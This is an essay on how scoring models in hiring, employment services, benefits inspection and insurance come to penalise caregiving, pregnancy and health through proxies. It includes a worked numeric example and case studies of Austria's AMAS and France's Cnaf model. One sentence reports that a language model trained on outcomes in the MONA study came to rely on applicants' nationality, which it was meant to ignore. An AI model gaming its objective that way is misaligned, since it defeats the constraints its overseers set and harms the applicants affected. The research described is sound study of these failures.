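# Learned Models That Penalise Traits Human Evaluators Are Meant to Ignore

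## How a model comes to penalise a trait that people set aside

Employers, lenders and public agencies often work under rules that tell them to disregard certain facts about the people they assess. A manager who learns that an applicant is pregnant, for example, is not allowed to mark her down for it. These rules come from law or professional custom, and they are directed at the people who make the decisions. Many of these organisations now use statistical models that score applicants by predicting an outcome, such as whether a new employee will stay for a year or a borrower will repay. Developers build such a model from records of past cases. It contains no rule about what to disregard unless somebody adds one, which is harder than it looks.

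The facts that matter here concern caregiving, pregnancy and health. Caregiving means looking after a child, a parent or another dependent. Pregnancy includes signs that someone may soon become pregnant. Health includes illness, disability and genetic risk of disease. Below, a *trait* is any such fact that a norm requires evaluators to set aside. The *penalty* is how much the trait lowers a score or selection rate when other qualifications are equal.

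### Facts that predict and may not count

Some traits should be given no weight because they carry no information about the outcome being predicted. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Colour ordinarily has no bearing on speed, so the coach loses nothing by ignoring it, and a model fitted to enough race times would also give it no weight. In this case, ignoring colour is consistent with both accurate prediction and the rule against silly criteria.

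Caregiving, pregnancy and health are different, because they often predict what the decision maker cares about. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) point out in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that pregnancy, or evidence that it is likely, would probably predict an extended leave of absence. A disability may predict the cost of adjustments or of group health insurance. US employment law still forbids employers to act on these facts. Similarly, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite laws in many US states that limit how far car insurers may count events such as the death of a spouse or child, even though a bereavement can lead to financial hardship and so to a higher chance of a claim. Insurers that obey these laws lose some accuracy. Legislators accept this loss to spread risk across society and to avoid discouraging people from doing valuable things, among other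 reasons.

Prince and Schwarcz call a trait "directly predictive" when no unobjectionable data available to the model captures its predictive power more directly. A ban on using such a trait requires the decision maker to ignore useful information, and a procedure designed to extract useful information will work against the ban.

### Copying decisions and predicting outcomes

Developers train scoring models in two main ways, which treat the norm very differently. They can train a model to reproduce past decisions by human evaluators, as when a school trains software on teachers' essay grades. Or they can choose a *target*, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, and the data then determine which facts count and how much. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this second method "predictive optimization".

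The mathematics of the second route is short. Write Y for the target, equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and X for the data fields about a person. As the same textbook explains in its chapter *Classification*, the score with the smallest average squared error is

r(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the share of successes among people whose fields have the values x. Any field that shifts this share shifts the score. Nothing in the formula separates a fact that may count from one that may not.

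Now suppose that a firm's recruiters really do ignore caring responsibilities. They gave carers and other applicants with similar CVs similar marks, so a model that copies those marks accurately will learn to treat them alike, even though nobody wrote that norm down. The recruiters' restraint affected who got the job, but it had no effect on whether a carer, once hired, took three months off. A model trained on those outcomes will therefore give caring the weight that the recruiters withheld. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a simulated loan task. A language model trained on outcomes came to depend on applicants' nationality, which it was meant to ignore, while one trained on approval of its individual steps did not.

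A model that imitates human decisions leaves out the trait only as far as the people did, and whether they did is an empirical question. If the recruiters quietly marked carers down, the model will too. A model can also match human decisions for different reasons. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an essay grader that reproduces teachers' marks fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, regardless of whether the argument is coherent. The routes also overlap, because many supposedly objective targets are human judgements, such as next year's performance rating, which is a manager's opinion.

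### Why deleting the field does not remove the trait

Withholding a sensitive data field from a model may not stop the model from penalising the trait. The withheld field is an *excluded variable*, and computer scientists call the practice "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this practice ineffective because the remaining fields contain *proxies*, data that carries information about a trait and can stand in for it. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Fagan (2025) gives the example of a promotion model that ignores sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave.

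An auditor can easily spot a single field that reveals sex, such as paternity leave, but combinations of weaker signals are harder to spot. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States when the paper was written. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such signals, and together they can identify sex with high accuracy. If developers delete the sex field from a model that relied on it and refit the model on a rich enough data set, they can produce an essentially equivalent model from the remaining fields.

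*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) measured this in a model with 90 inputs. The input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73 with it, while a weighted combination of 58 inputs exceeded 0.85. Exempting any one variable from scrutiny made little difference, because related variables formed a proxy nearly as strong. The problem grows with the number of inputs, since a small set of hand-picked fields may hold no good substitute for the missing trait.

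Whether extra data helps or hurts depends on why the trait predicts the target. Prince and Schwarcz describe a job in which height matters and the model has data on neither height nor sex. The model may then use shopping or viewing habits as a proxy for sex, because sex is a proxy for height. Adding height data fixes the problem. Extra data doesn't fix it for the Huntington's disease gene, which causes the illness directly, so no acceptable measurement can replace it as a predictor. Every added field, such as family history or visits to a support group's website, could instead help the model infer who carries the gene. When the target is unbroken attendance, pregnancy is more like the Huntington's case than the height case. In an opinion article for the health news site STAT, quoted in Skadden Fellowships' *Anya Prince Reports on Pregnancy Discrimination and the Rise of AI* (2024), Prince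 called proxy discrimination over pregnancy "essentially inevitable" while US privacy law leaves so much reproductive data unprotected.

That is a strong word for a claim about deployed systems, and the claim rests on an argument about how models work, not a count of cases. The mechanism itself is easy to verify with arithmetic.

### A worked example

An employer wants to rank applicants by their chance of working for a year without a long break. Under that wording, someone who takes four months' leave to nurse a parent counts as a failure, exactly like someone who quits. Suppose the true chance of success is

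0.80 − 0.20 (if the applicant is a carer) − 0.04 (if the CV has a gap).

The small deduction for a CV gap might reflect rusty skills. One applicant in five is a carer, and 80% of carers have a gap, compared with 10% of other applicants.

A model with both the gap and carer fields reproduces these chances, but a model without the carer field can only average over everyone with the same gap status. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 160 carers and 80 others have a gap on their CVs. Two thirds of the people with gaps are then carers, so the average chance for that group is 0.76 − 0.20 × 2/3 = 0.627. Of the 760 people without a gap, only 40 (about 5.3%) are carers, so the average chance for the group is 0.80 − 0.20 × 0.053 = 0.789.

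| Applicant | Number in 1,000 | Score with the carer field | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer, gap | 160 | 0.560 | 0.627 |
| Carer, no gap | 40 | 0.600 | 0.789 |
| Not a carer, gap | 80 | 0.760 | 0.627 |
| Not a carer, no gap | 720 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

With the carer field hidden, a gap lowers an applicant's score by 16.3 points (hundredths of the score). The gap's own effect accounts for 4 of those points, and the other 12.3 are the caring penalty, which the model now applies to the gap. Econometricians call this omitted variable bias, where a field left in the model absorbs the effect of a correlated field left out. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes an audit based on the same idea, in which the auditor fits the model with and without the trait and compares the weight on the suspect field. Here the weight on the gap would rise from 4 points to 16.3 once the auditor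 removes the carer field, and the auditor would conclude that the gap is a proxy for caring.

Some of the people penalised are not carers. An applicant who spent a year travelling, or who lost a job in a recession, drops from 0.760 to 0.627 because most people with a similar CV were looking after someone. The 40 carers without a gap gain almost 19 points and become indistinguishable from everyone else.

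Hiding the field from the model halves the carers' disadvantage. With the field included, carers average 0.568 and others 0.796, a difference of 22.8 points. Without it, carers average 0.659 and others 0.773, a difference of 11.4 points.

Part of that remainder comes from the gap's own 4-point effect. Gaps are 70 percentage points more common among carers, so this effect would put carers 2.8 points behind on average even if caring counted for nothing. The other 8.6 points come from the gap's use as a signal of caring. Prince and Schwarcz's main distinction is between these two kinds of effect. A neutral practice that happens to fall harder on a protected group has what US lawyers call a disparate impact. It becomes proxy discrimination when it is useful to the decision maker at least partly because it tracks the group. They imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members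 of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the model took genetic risk into account, so it is a proxy for genes. It would still predict claims after adjusting for race, so it is probably not a proxy for race, even though Black customers bear the cost.

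Differences in average score can also understate the effect on people when an employer applies a cut-off. Suppose the firm interviews everyone who scores above 0.70. With the carer field, it rejects every carer and nobody else. Without the field, it rejects everyone with a gap, including 80% of carers and 10% of the rest. If caring had counted for nothing, everyone would have scored 0.76 or 0.80 and been interviewed.

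Giving the model more fields about each applicant makes the problem in this example worse. A second field might record a spell of part-time work. Assume that this is as common among carers and as rare among others as the gap is, that it has no effect of its own on success, and that it is independent of the gap within each group. An applicant with both the gap and the part-time work then has a 94% probability of being a carer, and the average difference between carers and others rises from 11.4 points back to 15.3. With enough such fields, the difference approaches the full 22.8 points.

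A model fitted to the marks of recruiters who took 4 points off for a gap and nothing for caring would instead score applicants at 0.80 without a gap and 0.76 with one, whether or not it had a carer field. The gap would not serve as a proxy for caring, because caring never affected the marks.

### Whether the target is at fault

The problem may have begun earlier, when somebody decided that taking leave counted as failure. Much of the 20-point deduction for carers could come from that definition alone. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would call this a possible mismatch between the target and the employer's goal, and they note that organisations tend to choose targets for which data is easy to get. In this case, the payroll system records attendance but not how well people work.

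Their main illustration is a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. The developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races because of disparities in who sought and received care, so the algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from the extra care. The usual explanation is that the developers chose a poor proxy for medical need. The textbook adds that the healthcare system's real goal may have been to cut costs, in which case predicting costs suited that goal and the fault lay in the goal itself.

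If the employer wants people who do the job well, it can redefine success so that protected leave counts neither for nor against anyone. If this shrinks the deduction for carers from 0.20 to 0.05, the average difference between carers and others falls to 7.8 points with the carer field in the model and to 4.9 without it, which is a bigger improvement than deleting the field achieved under the old target. If the employer wants unbroken attendance, the old target already matches its goal, and any objection has to be to the goal itself.

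Choosing a better target is therefore a worthwhile first step, but it will seldom be enough, because even a well-chosen outcome reflects the workplace that produced it. Amazon abandoned a recruiting model that favoured men through proxies on their CVs. Prince and Schwarcz suggest one likely explanation is that men had been more productive there because the company's culture favoured them. Similarly, when carers leave because their shifts are unpredictable, the records show only that they left. Some traits will also predict success under any honest definition of it. Pregnancy, for example, helps predict who will complete a six-month post, however carefully the employer words the target, and the law still forbids the employer to choose on that basis.

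### Excluded variables and excluded reasons

In that case, the law forbids a consideration. An *excluded reason* is a consideration that must not count in a given decision, whatever data reveals it, though it may count in other decisions. (The philosopher Joseph Raz calls a rule of this kind an "exclusionary reason", meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons.) The worked example excluded the variable but not the reason, because caring still lowered people's scores through the gap after the carer field was removed.

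The gap also shows why a list of banned fields cannot express the rule. This one field reflects both rusty skills, which the employer may weigh, and caring, which it may not. Keeping the field brings in a 12.3-point penalty for caring, while deleting it removes 4 points of legitimate information about skills. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on this problem. They write that withholding such variables often removes criteria of "demonstrable and justifiable relevance to the decision at hand".

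In other cases the decision maker needs to know about a trait that must not count in the decision. US law, as Prince and Schwarcz describe it, prohibits discrimination on the basis of pregnancy and also obliges employers to accommodate women whom pregnancy temporarily disables. An employer cannot arrange lighter duties for a pregnant worker without knowing that she is pregnant. Similarly, disability law protects people who can do the essential parts of a job with reasonable accommodation, and an employer cannot work out what is reasonable without knowing what the disability is. The employer must therefore use the information to plan the work but give it no weight when choosing whom to hire.

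## What deployed scoring systems did with caregiving and health data

Public agencies also need to know about some of these traits. A job centre needs to know about care duties to suggest suitable hours, and a family-benefits office needs to know about a child to pay a child allowance. Agencies in Austria and France used such facts in scoring models and published their weights, so anyone can work out how each fact affected a score. The effect on the person depends on how the agency used the score. Austria's employment service planned to use it to allocate help, while the French agency uses it to allocate inspections.

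### Austria's forecast of job seekers' chances

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced AMAS, a system that would sort unemployed people by their chance of finding work. It was meant to direct a limited training budget to the people it would help most. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) sets out the method for Synthesis Forschung, the company that built the system. The short-term target is at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term target is at least 180 days within two years.

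The published equation is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about a person and converts the total s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Its reference person is a young man with Austrian citizenship, no more than compulsory schooling, a steady recent work record in services and a home in a favourable region. His total is 0.10, which gives him a 52% chance of meeting the short-term target. Being a woman changes the total by −0.14, having care duties by −0.15 and having a health impairment by −0.67. The health weight is almost as heavy as the one for being 50 or older (−0.70). For people who otherwise match the reference person, the weights give these chances:

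| Person | Total | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Man, with or without care duties | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Man with a health impairment | −0.57 | 36% |
| Woman with care duties and a health impairment | −0.86 | 30% |

The AMS model counts care duties only for women, so they don't lower a man's score even if he does all the caring. In a letter to Austria's ombud for equal treatment, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), the agency's chairman explained that in its data, care duties affected whether unemployed women found work but made no difference for unemployed men. The field records only whether a person has care duties, so the model lowers a woman's score by the same amount whether she does half the caring or all of it.

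The equation is one of 96, which differ by target, type of work history and length of unemployment. According to the letter, being a woman raises the score in versions for long spells of unemployment.

AMAS put anyone with a short-term chance above 66% in a high group, anyone with a long-term chance below 25% in a low group, and everyone else in a middle group. Under the plans in the letter, the high group would get limited service and no long courses, and the middle group would get closer advice. People in the low group could choose between AMS advisers and an outside provider offering at least twice as much support. The most expensive courses and job schemes would be available only if an adviser or provider expected them to help, which is hardest to argue for people with a low forecast. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), an analysis of the agency's documents, describes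 the plan as concentrating training money on the middle group.

A deduction could therefore help or hurt. A man whose total is 0.70 has a 67% chance, so he goes into the high group and gets little support. A woman with care duties and the same record has a total of 0.41 and a 60% chance, which puts her in the middle group, where most of the training money is. Near the lower threshold, a deduction would hurt her by moving her out of that group. The published equation is not enough to work out how often this would happen, because entry to the low group depends on the separate long-term model. According to the letter, women were overrepresented in the middle group and underrepresented in the other two, while older people were overrepresented in the low group.

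The AMS defended the weights as a description of the labour market. In the letter, it argued that the forecasts follow people's real chances as closely as possible and that it offers more help the lower those chances are. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes this defence as an appeal to the "harsh reality" of the market and objects, among other things, that a single yes-or-no field stands for every kind of ill health in every kind of job. The AMS admitted in the letter that a low forecast could keep someone out of training the agency funds, and that this could amount to indirect unequal treatment because the forecast draws on sex, age, care duties and health. It expected special programmes and earmarked budgets to keep that risk small.

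To decide whom to train, the agency needs to know how much a course would improve each person's chances of finding work, which even an accurate forecast of employment does not show. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that AMAS forecast people's chances with the support advisers were already giving, not their chances without it. A mother with a 20% chance of finding work might gain more from a course than a man with a 50% chance. The AMS's partial answer was its experience that expensive programmes did little for the high and low groups. However, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* warns that withholding support can make a low forecast come true. People in the low group get less training and find fewer jobs, and when the developers refit the model on their records, it forecasts lower chances for similar people.

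Achterhold and colleagues also tested the model on outside data from 678 job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. They rebuilt the version of AMAS for young adults from its published weights and compared its forecasts with what happened. On the 30% of the sample they held back for testing, the forecasts were right 67% of the time. Only half of the people the model placed in the high group found enough work to meet the target, compared with 73% in the model's documentation.

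In this version, being a woman raised the score and care duties lowered it steeply. The care weight of −1.05 cuts the odds of finding work by 91% if it is a base-10 logarithm, as it is labelled in the study's table, or by 65% if it is a natural logarithm. The care weight in the main equation cuts the odds by 14%.

The model's positive coefficient for women overstated their advantage in finding work. In the test data, young women found work more often than young men by 9 percentage points, but the model put them in the high-chance group more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find enough work, it wrongly put women in that group more often than men, also by 19 points. That group gets the least support, so these errors would have denied young women help they needed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test data covered only about 200 people.

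It is not known how the sorting would have affected people's careers. In April 2019 the AMS wrote that it had not yet treated anyone differently because of a score, and the national launch planned for the start of 2021 did not happen. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, citing the lack of a legal basis and prohibited profiling. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the agency then had to delete everything it had developed, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million.

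On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the score, so AMAS did not make the kind of automated decision that EU data protection law prohibits. The AMS had reported that advisers agreed with the model in three out of four cases and tended to be slightly more pessimistic in the rest. The dispute concerned how much the advisers decided, not whether care duties or ill health may lower a score. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said the agency would not revive the project.

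### Whom the French family-benefits agency inspects

France's Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) heads a network of 101 local offices that pay benefits to 13.8 million households. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the model that has helped these offices choose files to inspect since January 2026. The model targets overpayments of more than €600 over six months, whether they result from fraud or an honest mistake. Households selected for inspection may have to send in documents or receive a home visit. An inspection can also reveal that the office owes the household money, but the model does not look for underpayments.

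Cnaf left out nationality, gender, address and place of residence to limit discrimination. It also left out behavioural data, such as log-ins to a claimant's account, and records of earlier inspections and disputes. It kept data on claimants' economic situation, which it considered unavoidable.

The model has two parts because the French state now fills in part of the income declaration for people who claim the minimum income or the top-up for low earners. The part for months before this change uses 17 variables, and the part for later months uses 11. Both include the work situation of the claimant and spouse, whether there is a child over 19, income, average benefits, a trigger linked to the childcare subsidy, and whether a guardian manages the file, which can indicate incapacity. The part for earlier months also includes children's activities, child maintenance and two family benefits.

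Cnaf published the weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that a fact doubles the odds of an overpayment compared with a reference category, with the other fields equal. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing of 30 January 2026 by a digital-rights group and 14 other organisations, lists many of them:

| Fact about the household | 17-variable part | 11-variable part |
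|---|---|---|
| Spouse not in work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Student child over 16 | 1.5 | not used |
| Child over 16 with no activity | 1.6 | not used |
| Child maintenance may be payable | 1.9 | not used |
| Benefit for families with three or more children | 1.4 to 1.9 | not used |
| Average benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

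For a household with an 18% risk of overpayment, an odds ratio of 2.1 for a child over 19 raises that risk to 32%.

Neither part has a field for single parenthood. The closest is the field for the couple's work situation, which puts 98% of single parents in a large "other situations" category. This is the reference category, so it adds nothing to their scores. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the agency's ethics committee, accepts that this field does not discriminate directly against single parents. Single parents nevertheless make up 43% of the top 5% of scores in the 17-variable part and 40% in the 11-variable part. In the previous model, from 2018, they made up 49% of the top 1%.

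Single parents' files contain more overpayments, which partly explains their share of the top scores. According to the minutes, 31% of their files have long-running overpayments, compared with 18% of all files. But single parents account for only 27% of the long and large overpayments. If these figures use the same definition, about 16% of households produce 27% of the overpayments and receive at least 40% of the top scores. Ranking adds to this concentration because a group with a moderately higher average risk can be heavily overrepresented among the highest scores, even when every score is accurate.

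How many single parents this affects depends on how far down the list inspectors go. According to the minutes, if inspectors checked the top 1% of households, or 138,000 files, about half, or 69,000, would belong to single parents. If they checked the top 5%, the share would fall to between 40% and 43%, but the number would rise to at least 276,000. Cnaf carried out about 160,000 score-based inspections in 2024, and the working group expected it to carry out many more.

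Cnaf's statisticians also compared other groups' shares of the top 5% with their shares of all claimants. According to La Quadrature du Net, households with children and recipients of the allowance for raising a disabled child are overrepresented in the top 5%, as are women among single parents. The ethics working group asked for the single-parent analysis to be repeated for disability, using receipt of particular benefits to indicate disability.

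### Data needed to pay a benefit and used to target checks

The 15 organisations have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the scoring system (case 498440). They argue that the system discriminates directly because it uses family situation and economic vulnerability to raise scores. Their filing quotes a reply of 20 January 2026 in which Cnaf says the criteria are indispensable for calculating entitlements and taking account of the household. A benefits office has to know the children's ages, for example, to work out what it owes a family.

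The applicants accept that Cnaf can count children to calculate a benefit, which treats nobody less favourably. They argue that Cnaf confuses this with counting children to choose whom to inspect, which treats some people less favourably whenever the odds ratio is above 1.

The applicants are right that using family data to calculate benefits does not justify using it to select households for inspection. Cnaf would have to show that inspections are part of the same task, paying the correct amount. That argument has some merit, because a household's entitlement may change when a grown-up child leaves education or starts earning, so files with older children may go out of date more easily. The minutes give a similar explanation for the field about a spouse who is not in work, since offices often seem to hold incomplete or outdated information about that spouse's job and earnings. If so, family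 situation matters to the model only because it makes a file less reliable, but a parent whose file is accurate still faces a higher chance of inspection.

The applicants' test also has a technical weakness, because whether an odds ratio is above 1 depends on the choice of reference category. If households with a non-working spouse were the reference, their ratio would be 1, the present reference category's would be about 0.77, and the ranking would not change. The AMS made the same point when the ombud asked why its reference person was a young man. A sound test has to compare people who have the trait with similar people who do not, whatever the reference category.

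The applicants also claim indirect discrimination, relying on the study of the top 5%. Cnaf disputes the study's reliability, although its own statistics department produced it. The applicants reply that the study covered all claimants in 2024, so sampling error does not arise, and that score-based inspections reached about 1.9% of households in 2021, well within the top 5%. Cnaf's stronger argument is that any selection method burdens some group. It says that its model, by construction, selects low-income households for inspection more often than richer ones, and that random selection or a focus on the largest payments would burden other groups. Random selection would at least give every household the same chance of inspection, but it would lead to many more fruitless checks, since only about 18% of files contain a long-running overpayment.

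The two sides also disagree about whether a person or the score makes the decision, the issue that decided the Austrian case. Cnaf says that inspectors decide and do not see the scores directly. The applicants answer that inspectors work from lists ordered by score, and cite a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score from the German company SCHUFA as a decision in itself. The minutes contain evidence for both positions. Inspectors checked almost every file in the top 1%, yet under the 2018 model 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more went a year without an inspection.

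### Systems without a published list of weights

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model combined 315 inputs, including parenthood, through 500 decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions about their data. Parenthood can matter in one branch of a tree and not in another, so its effect depends on the rest of a person's file and cannot be read from a simple list of weights. An auditor has to use a *counterfactual test*, which changes only the trait in the model's input and measures how the output changes. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and concluded in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) that it was inaccurate and unfair. The city had stopped using it in 2021.

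A counterfactual test can miss much of a penalty because changing the parenthood field leaves every proxy for parenthood unchanged. In the earlier worked example, such a test would detect no caring penalty once the employer had removed the carer field.

Researchers without access to employers' hiring models can still test them by sending out applications and counting the replies. One field study sent CVs with parental gaps to 211 US job advertisements that used semi-automated hiring. Replies show how applicants are treated, so this design comes closer to measuring harm than a list of model weights does. However, it cannot separate the software's part in a rejection from the recruiter's, and a study of this size can detect only large penalties. If each employer received one CV, half the CVs had a parental gap, and one application in ten normally drew a reply, the margin of error on the difference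 between the two groups would be about 8 percentage points. The study would then probably miss a penalty that halved parents' chances of a reply.

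## The view that any predictive fact may count

An employer could respond to complaints about such scores by denying that anything is wrong. If carers do take more leave, a score that falls for carers is accurate, and the employer is only acting on its records. Insurers rely on the most developed version of this argument. Some economists also want models to use every predictive fact, but for a different reason, and they accept that the resulting decisions may need correcting.

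### Price should follow expected cost

In the insurers' view, each customer should pay the average cost of claims for people with the same known risks, plus a share of expenses. Actuaries call this price fair because no group of customers pays for another.

People who hold this view also warn that an insurer forced to ignore a risk may lose its low-risk customers. Suppose that 100 of an insurer's 1,000 customers have a chronic illness and claim €5,000 a year on average, while the other 900 claim €500. A single price has to be at least €950 to cover the claims, so healthy customers pay almost twice what they cost. If 300 of them cancel their policies, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to about €1,143, which gives more healthy people a reason to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. In the worst case only the ill remain, and they pay close to what they would have paid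 if the insurer had been allowed to consider their illness.

Similarly, a firm that ignores caring duties when hiring, while its rivals count them against applicants, will take on more than its share of carers and so have more absences to cover. But a law that binds every firm removes most of that disadvantage, just as compulsory insurance stops healthy customers from leaving. So adverse selection is a good argument against asking one firm to act alone, but a weaker one against a general rule.

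The fairness argument has a larger gap. An insurer can use claims data to show that a customer with a chronic illness costs €5,000 a year, but not that she should pay it herself. That conclusion also requires the premise that people should bear the costs they are expected to cause, which the rules on pregnancy, caring and health reject.

### Predicting first and correcting afterwards

The economists' argument does not depend on that premise. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) accept that a decision maker may want better results for a disadvantaged group, but they object to pursuing this aim by hiding data from the model: "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." In their college admissions example, including variables such as race could make the outcome more equal and more efficient.

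The same four economists set out the full argument in a later paper, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. It runs as follows:

1. A planner has a fixed number of places to fill. Write θ(g, w) for the expected outcome of a person in group g with other characteristics w.
2. The planner multiplies that outcome by a weight ψ for the person's group. A larger weight for the disadvantaged group expresses a concern for equality.
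3. She does best by ranking everyone on ψ × θ and admitting people from the top until the places run out.
4. Everyone in a group has the same weight, so this is equivalent to ranking people within each group by θ and setting a lower cut-off for the group with the larger weight.
5. Her concern for equality therefore changes the cut-offs and leaves θ alone. A less accurate θ would only lead her to pick the wrong people within each group, so she gives the model every field, including group membership.

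The earlier hiring example shows the attraction of this approach. With the carer field, the firm could keep its cut-off of 0.70 for most applicants and use 0.50 for carers. It would then interview everyone, as it would have done if caring had counted for nothing. (Averaging out, which scores everyone as if they had the average value of the trait, would produce the same ranking.)

Now suppose the firm has 760 places and wants carers to fill a fifth of them, matching their share of applicants. With the carer field, it can choose the strongest candidates in each group, and about 573 of its hires will complete the year without a long break. Without the field, it can reach the same number of carers only by picking some people with CV gaps at random, and about 570 will do so. The gain is small because a CV gap itself makes little difference to success in this example.

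The argument also applies to biased records. If managers underrate women in performance reviews, the reviews still contain some information about how well people work, and the planner can adjust for the bias afterwards if she has a sound idea of how large it is. She should discard the records only if she believes they contain no information about the outcome she cares about. Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on which outcome matters, but people don't agree when an employer counts protected leave as failure.

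An insurer who believes that price should follow cost regards the penalty on carers as correct. The economists regard it as a forecast that somebody may still have to offset by giving carers a larger weight. If nobody does, the two positions lead to the same decisions.

### When withholding information backfires

The best-known evidence against hiding information comes from US "ban the box" laws, which remove the question about criminal convictions from job application forms but still let employers check records later. Supporters expected the laws to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. The risk was that employers who couldn't see records at the application stage would use race to guess who had one.

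Agan and Starr (2018) tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, mostly for entry-level jobs in shops and restaurants. They sent them in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, before and after each place adopted its law in 2015. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction, whether he had a year's gap in employment, and whether he had a high-school diploma or a GED, a certificate for people who did not finish high school.

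Before the laws, white applicants to employers that asked about convictions received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After these employers dropped the question, the difference grew to 43%. Autor (2025), in *Crime, policy, and prejudice*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the callback rates at the employers that removed it:

| Applicant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no record | 13.4% | 10.3% |
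| Black, record | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| White, no record | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| White, record | 8.7% | 14.8% |

Black men without a record lost about 3 points, while white men with a record gained about 6. Employers seem to have treated every white applicant as if he had no record.

To separate the effect of the laws from other changes over the same months, Agan and Starr compared these employers with others that had never asked. The racial gap grew by about 4 percentage points more at these employers than at the others, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The comparison assumes that, without the laws, the gap would have changed in the same way at both kinds of employer. In an earlier version of the paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), they call this assumption plausible but acknowledge that their data cover too short a period to check it.

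The employers' guesses about criminal records were also inaccurate. According to the published study, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, and employers may lawfully consider it. Yet they gave it no more weight after the question was removed. Agan and Starr conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates.

This limits what the experiment shows about statistical models. A model fitted to accurate records would not produce exaggerated estimates, and it would have used the GED. It would still shift the penalty onto people who resemble those with the hidden trait, as happened in the hiring example to applicants with a CV gap but no caring duties. Similarly, an employer who does not know which applicants have children might mark down all women of about 30.

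Callbacks are only an early step towards a job, and the evidence on employment is much less clear. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers*, estimated that the laws cut employment by 3.4 percentage points among young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points among young, low-skilled Hispanic men. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how the laws had been coded. The estimates barely changed in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had emphasised, but in a much larger survey the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

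Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the period studied to 2019, by which time many more of the laws covered private employers, and found no systematic effect on the employment of men without a degree. Of the seven employment studies they counted, including their own, two found benefits, two found harm and three found no effect. They suggest the laws may do little because enforcement is difficult and many employers were already willing to hire people with records. They also warn that studies like theirs could miss a real effect, because many of the men surveyed have no record and errors in matching men to the laws that cover them shrink the estimates.

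The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for these laws, disputes the critics' conclusion. Its *Ban-the-Box “Statistical Discrimination” Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions* argues that racial discrimination causes the gap and long predates the laws. That is a fair point about blame, and it suggests enforcing the ban on racial discrimination instead of restoring the question. But it does not help a Black applicant without a record who can no longer show an employer that he has none. The experiment is good evidence that hiding a trait can hurt people who do not have it, but it does not establish that such rules reduce employment overall.

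### Injustice behind an accurate forecast

One objection to using every predictive fact applies even when the forecast is perfect. Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason not to do it. Better data helps when past injustice has made the data inaccurate, but injustice can also make people less healthy, less wealthy or less skilled, and accurate data records those effects. Suppose a landlord illegally left a building full of mould and a tenant developed asthma. An insurer who charges her more because of the asthma has measured her risk correctly, but the higher premium adds to the harm the landlord caused her.

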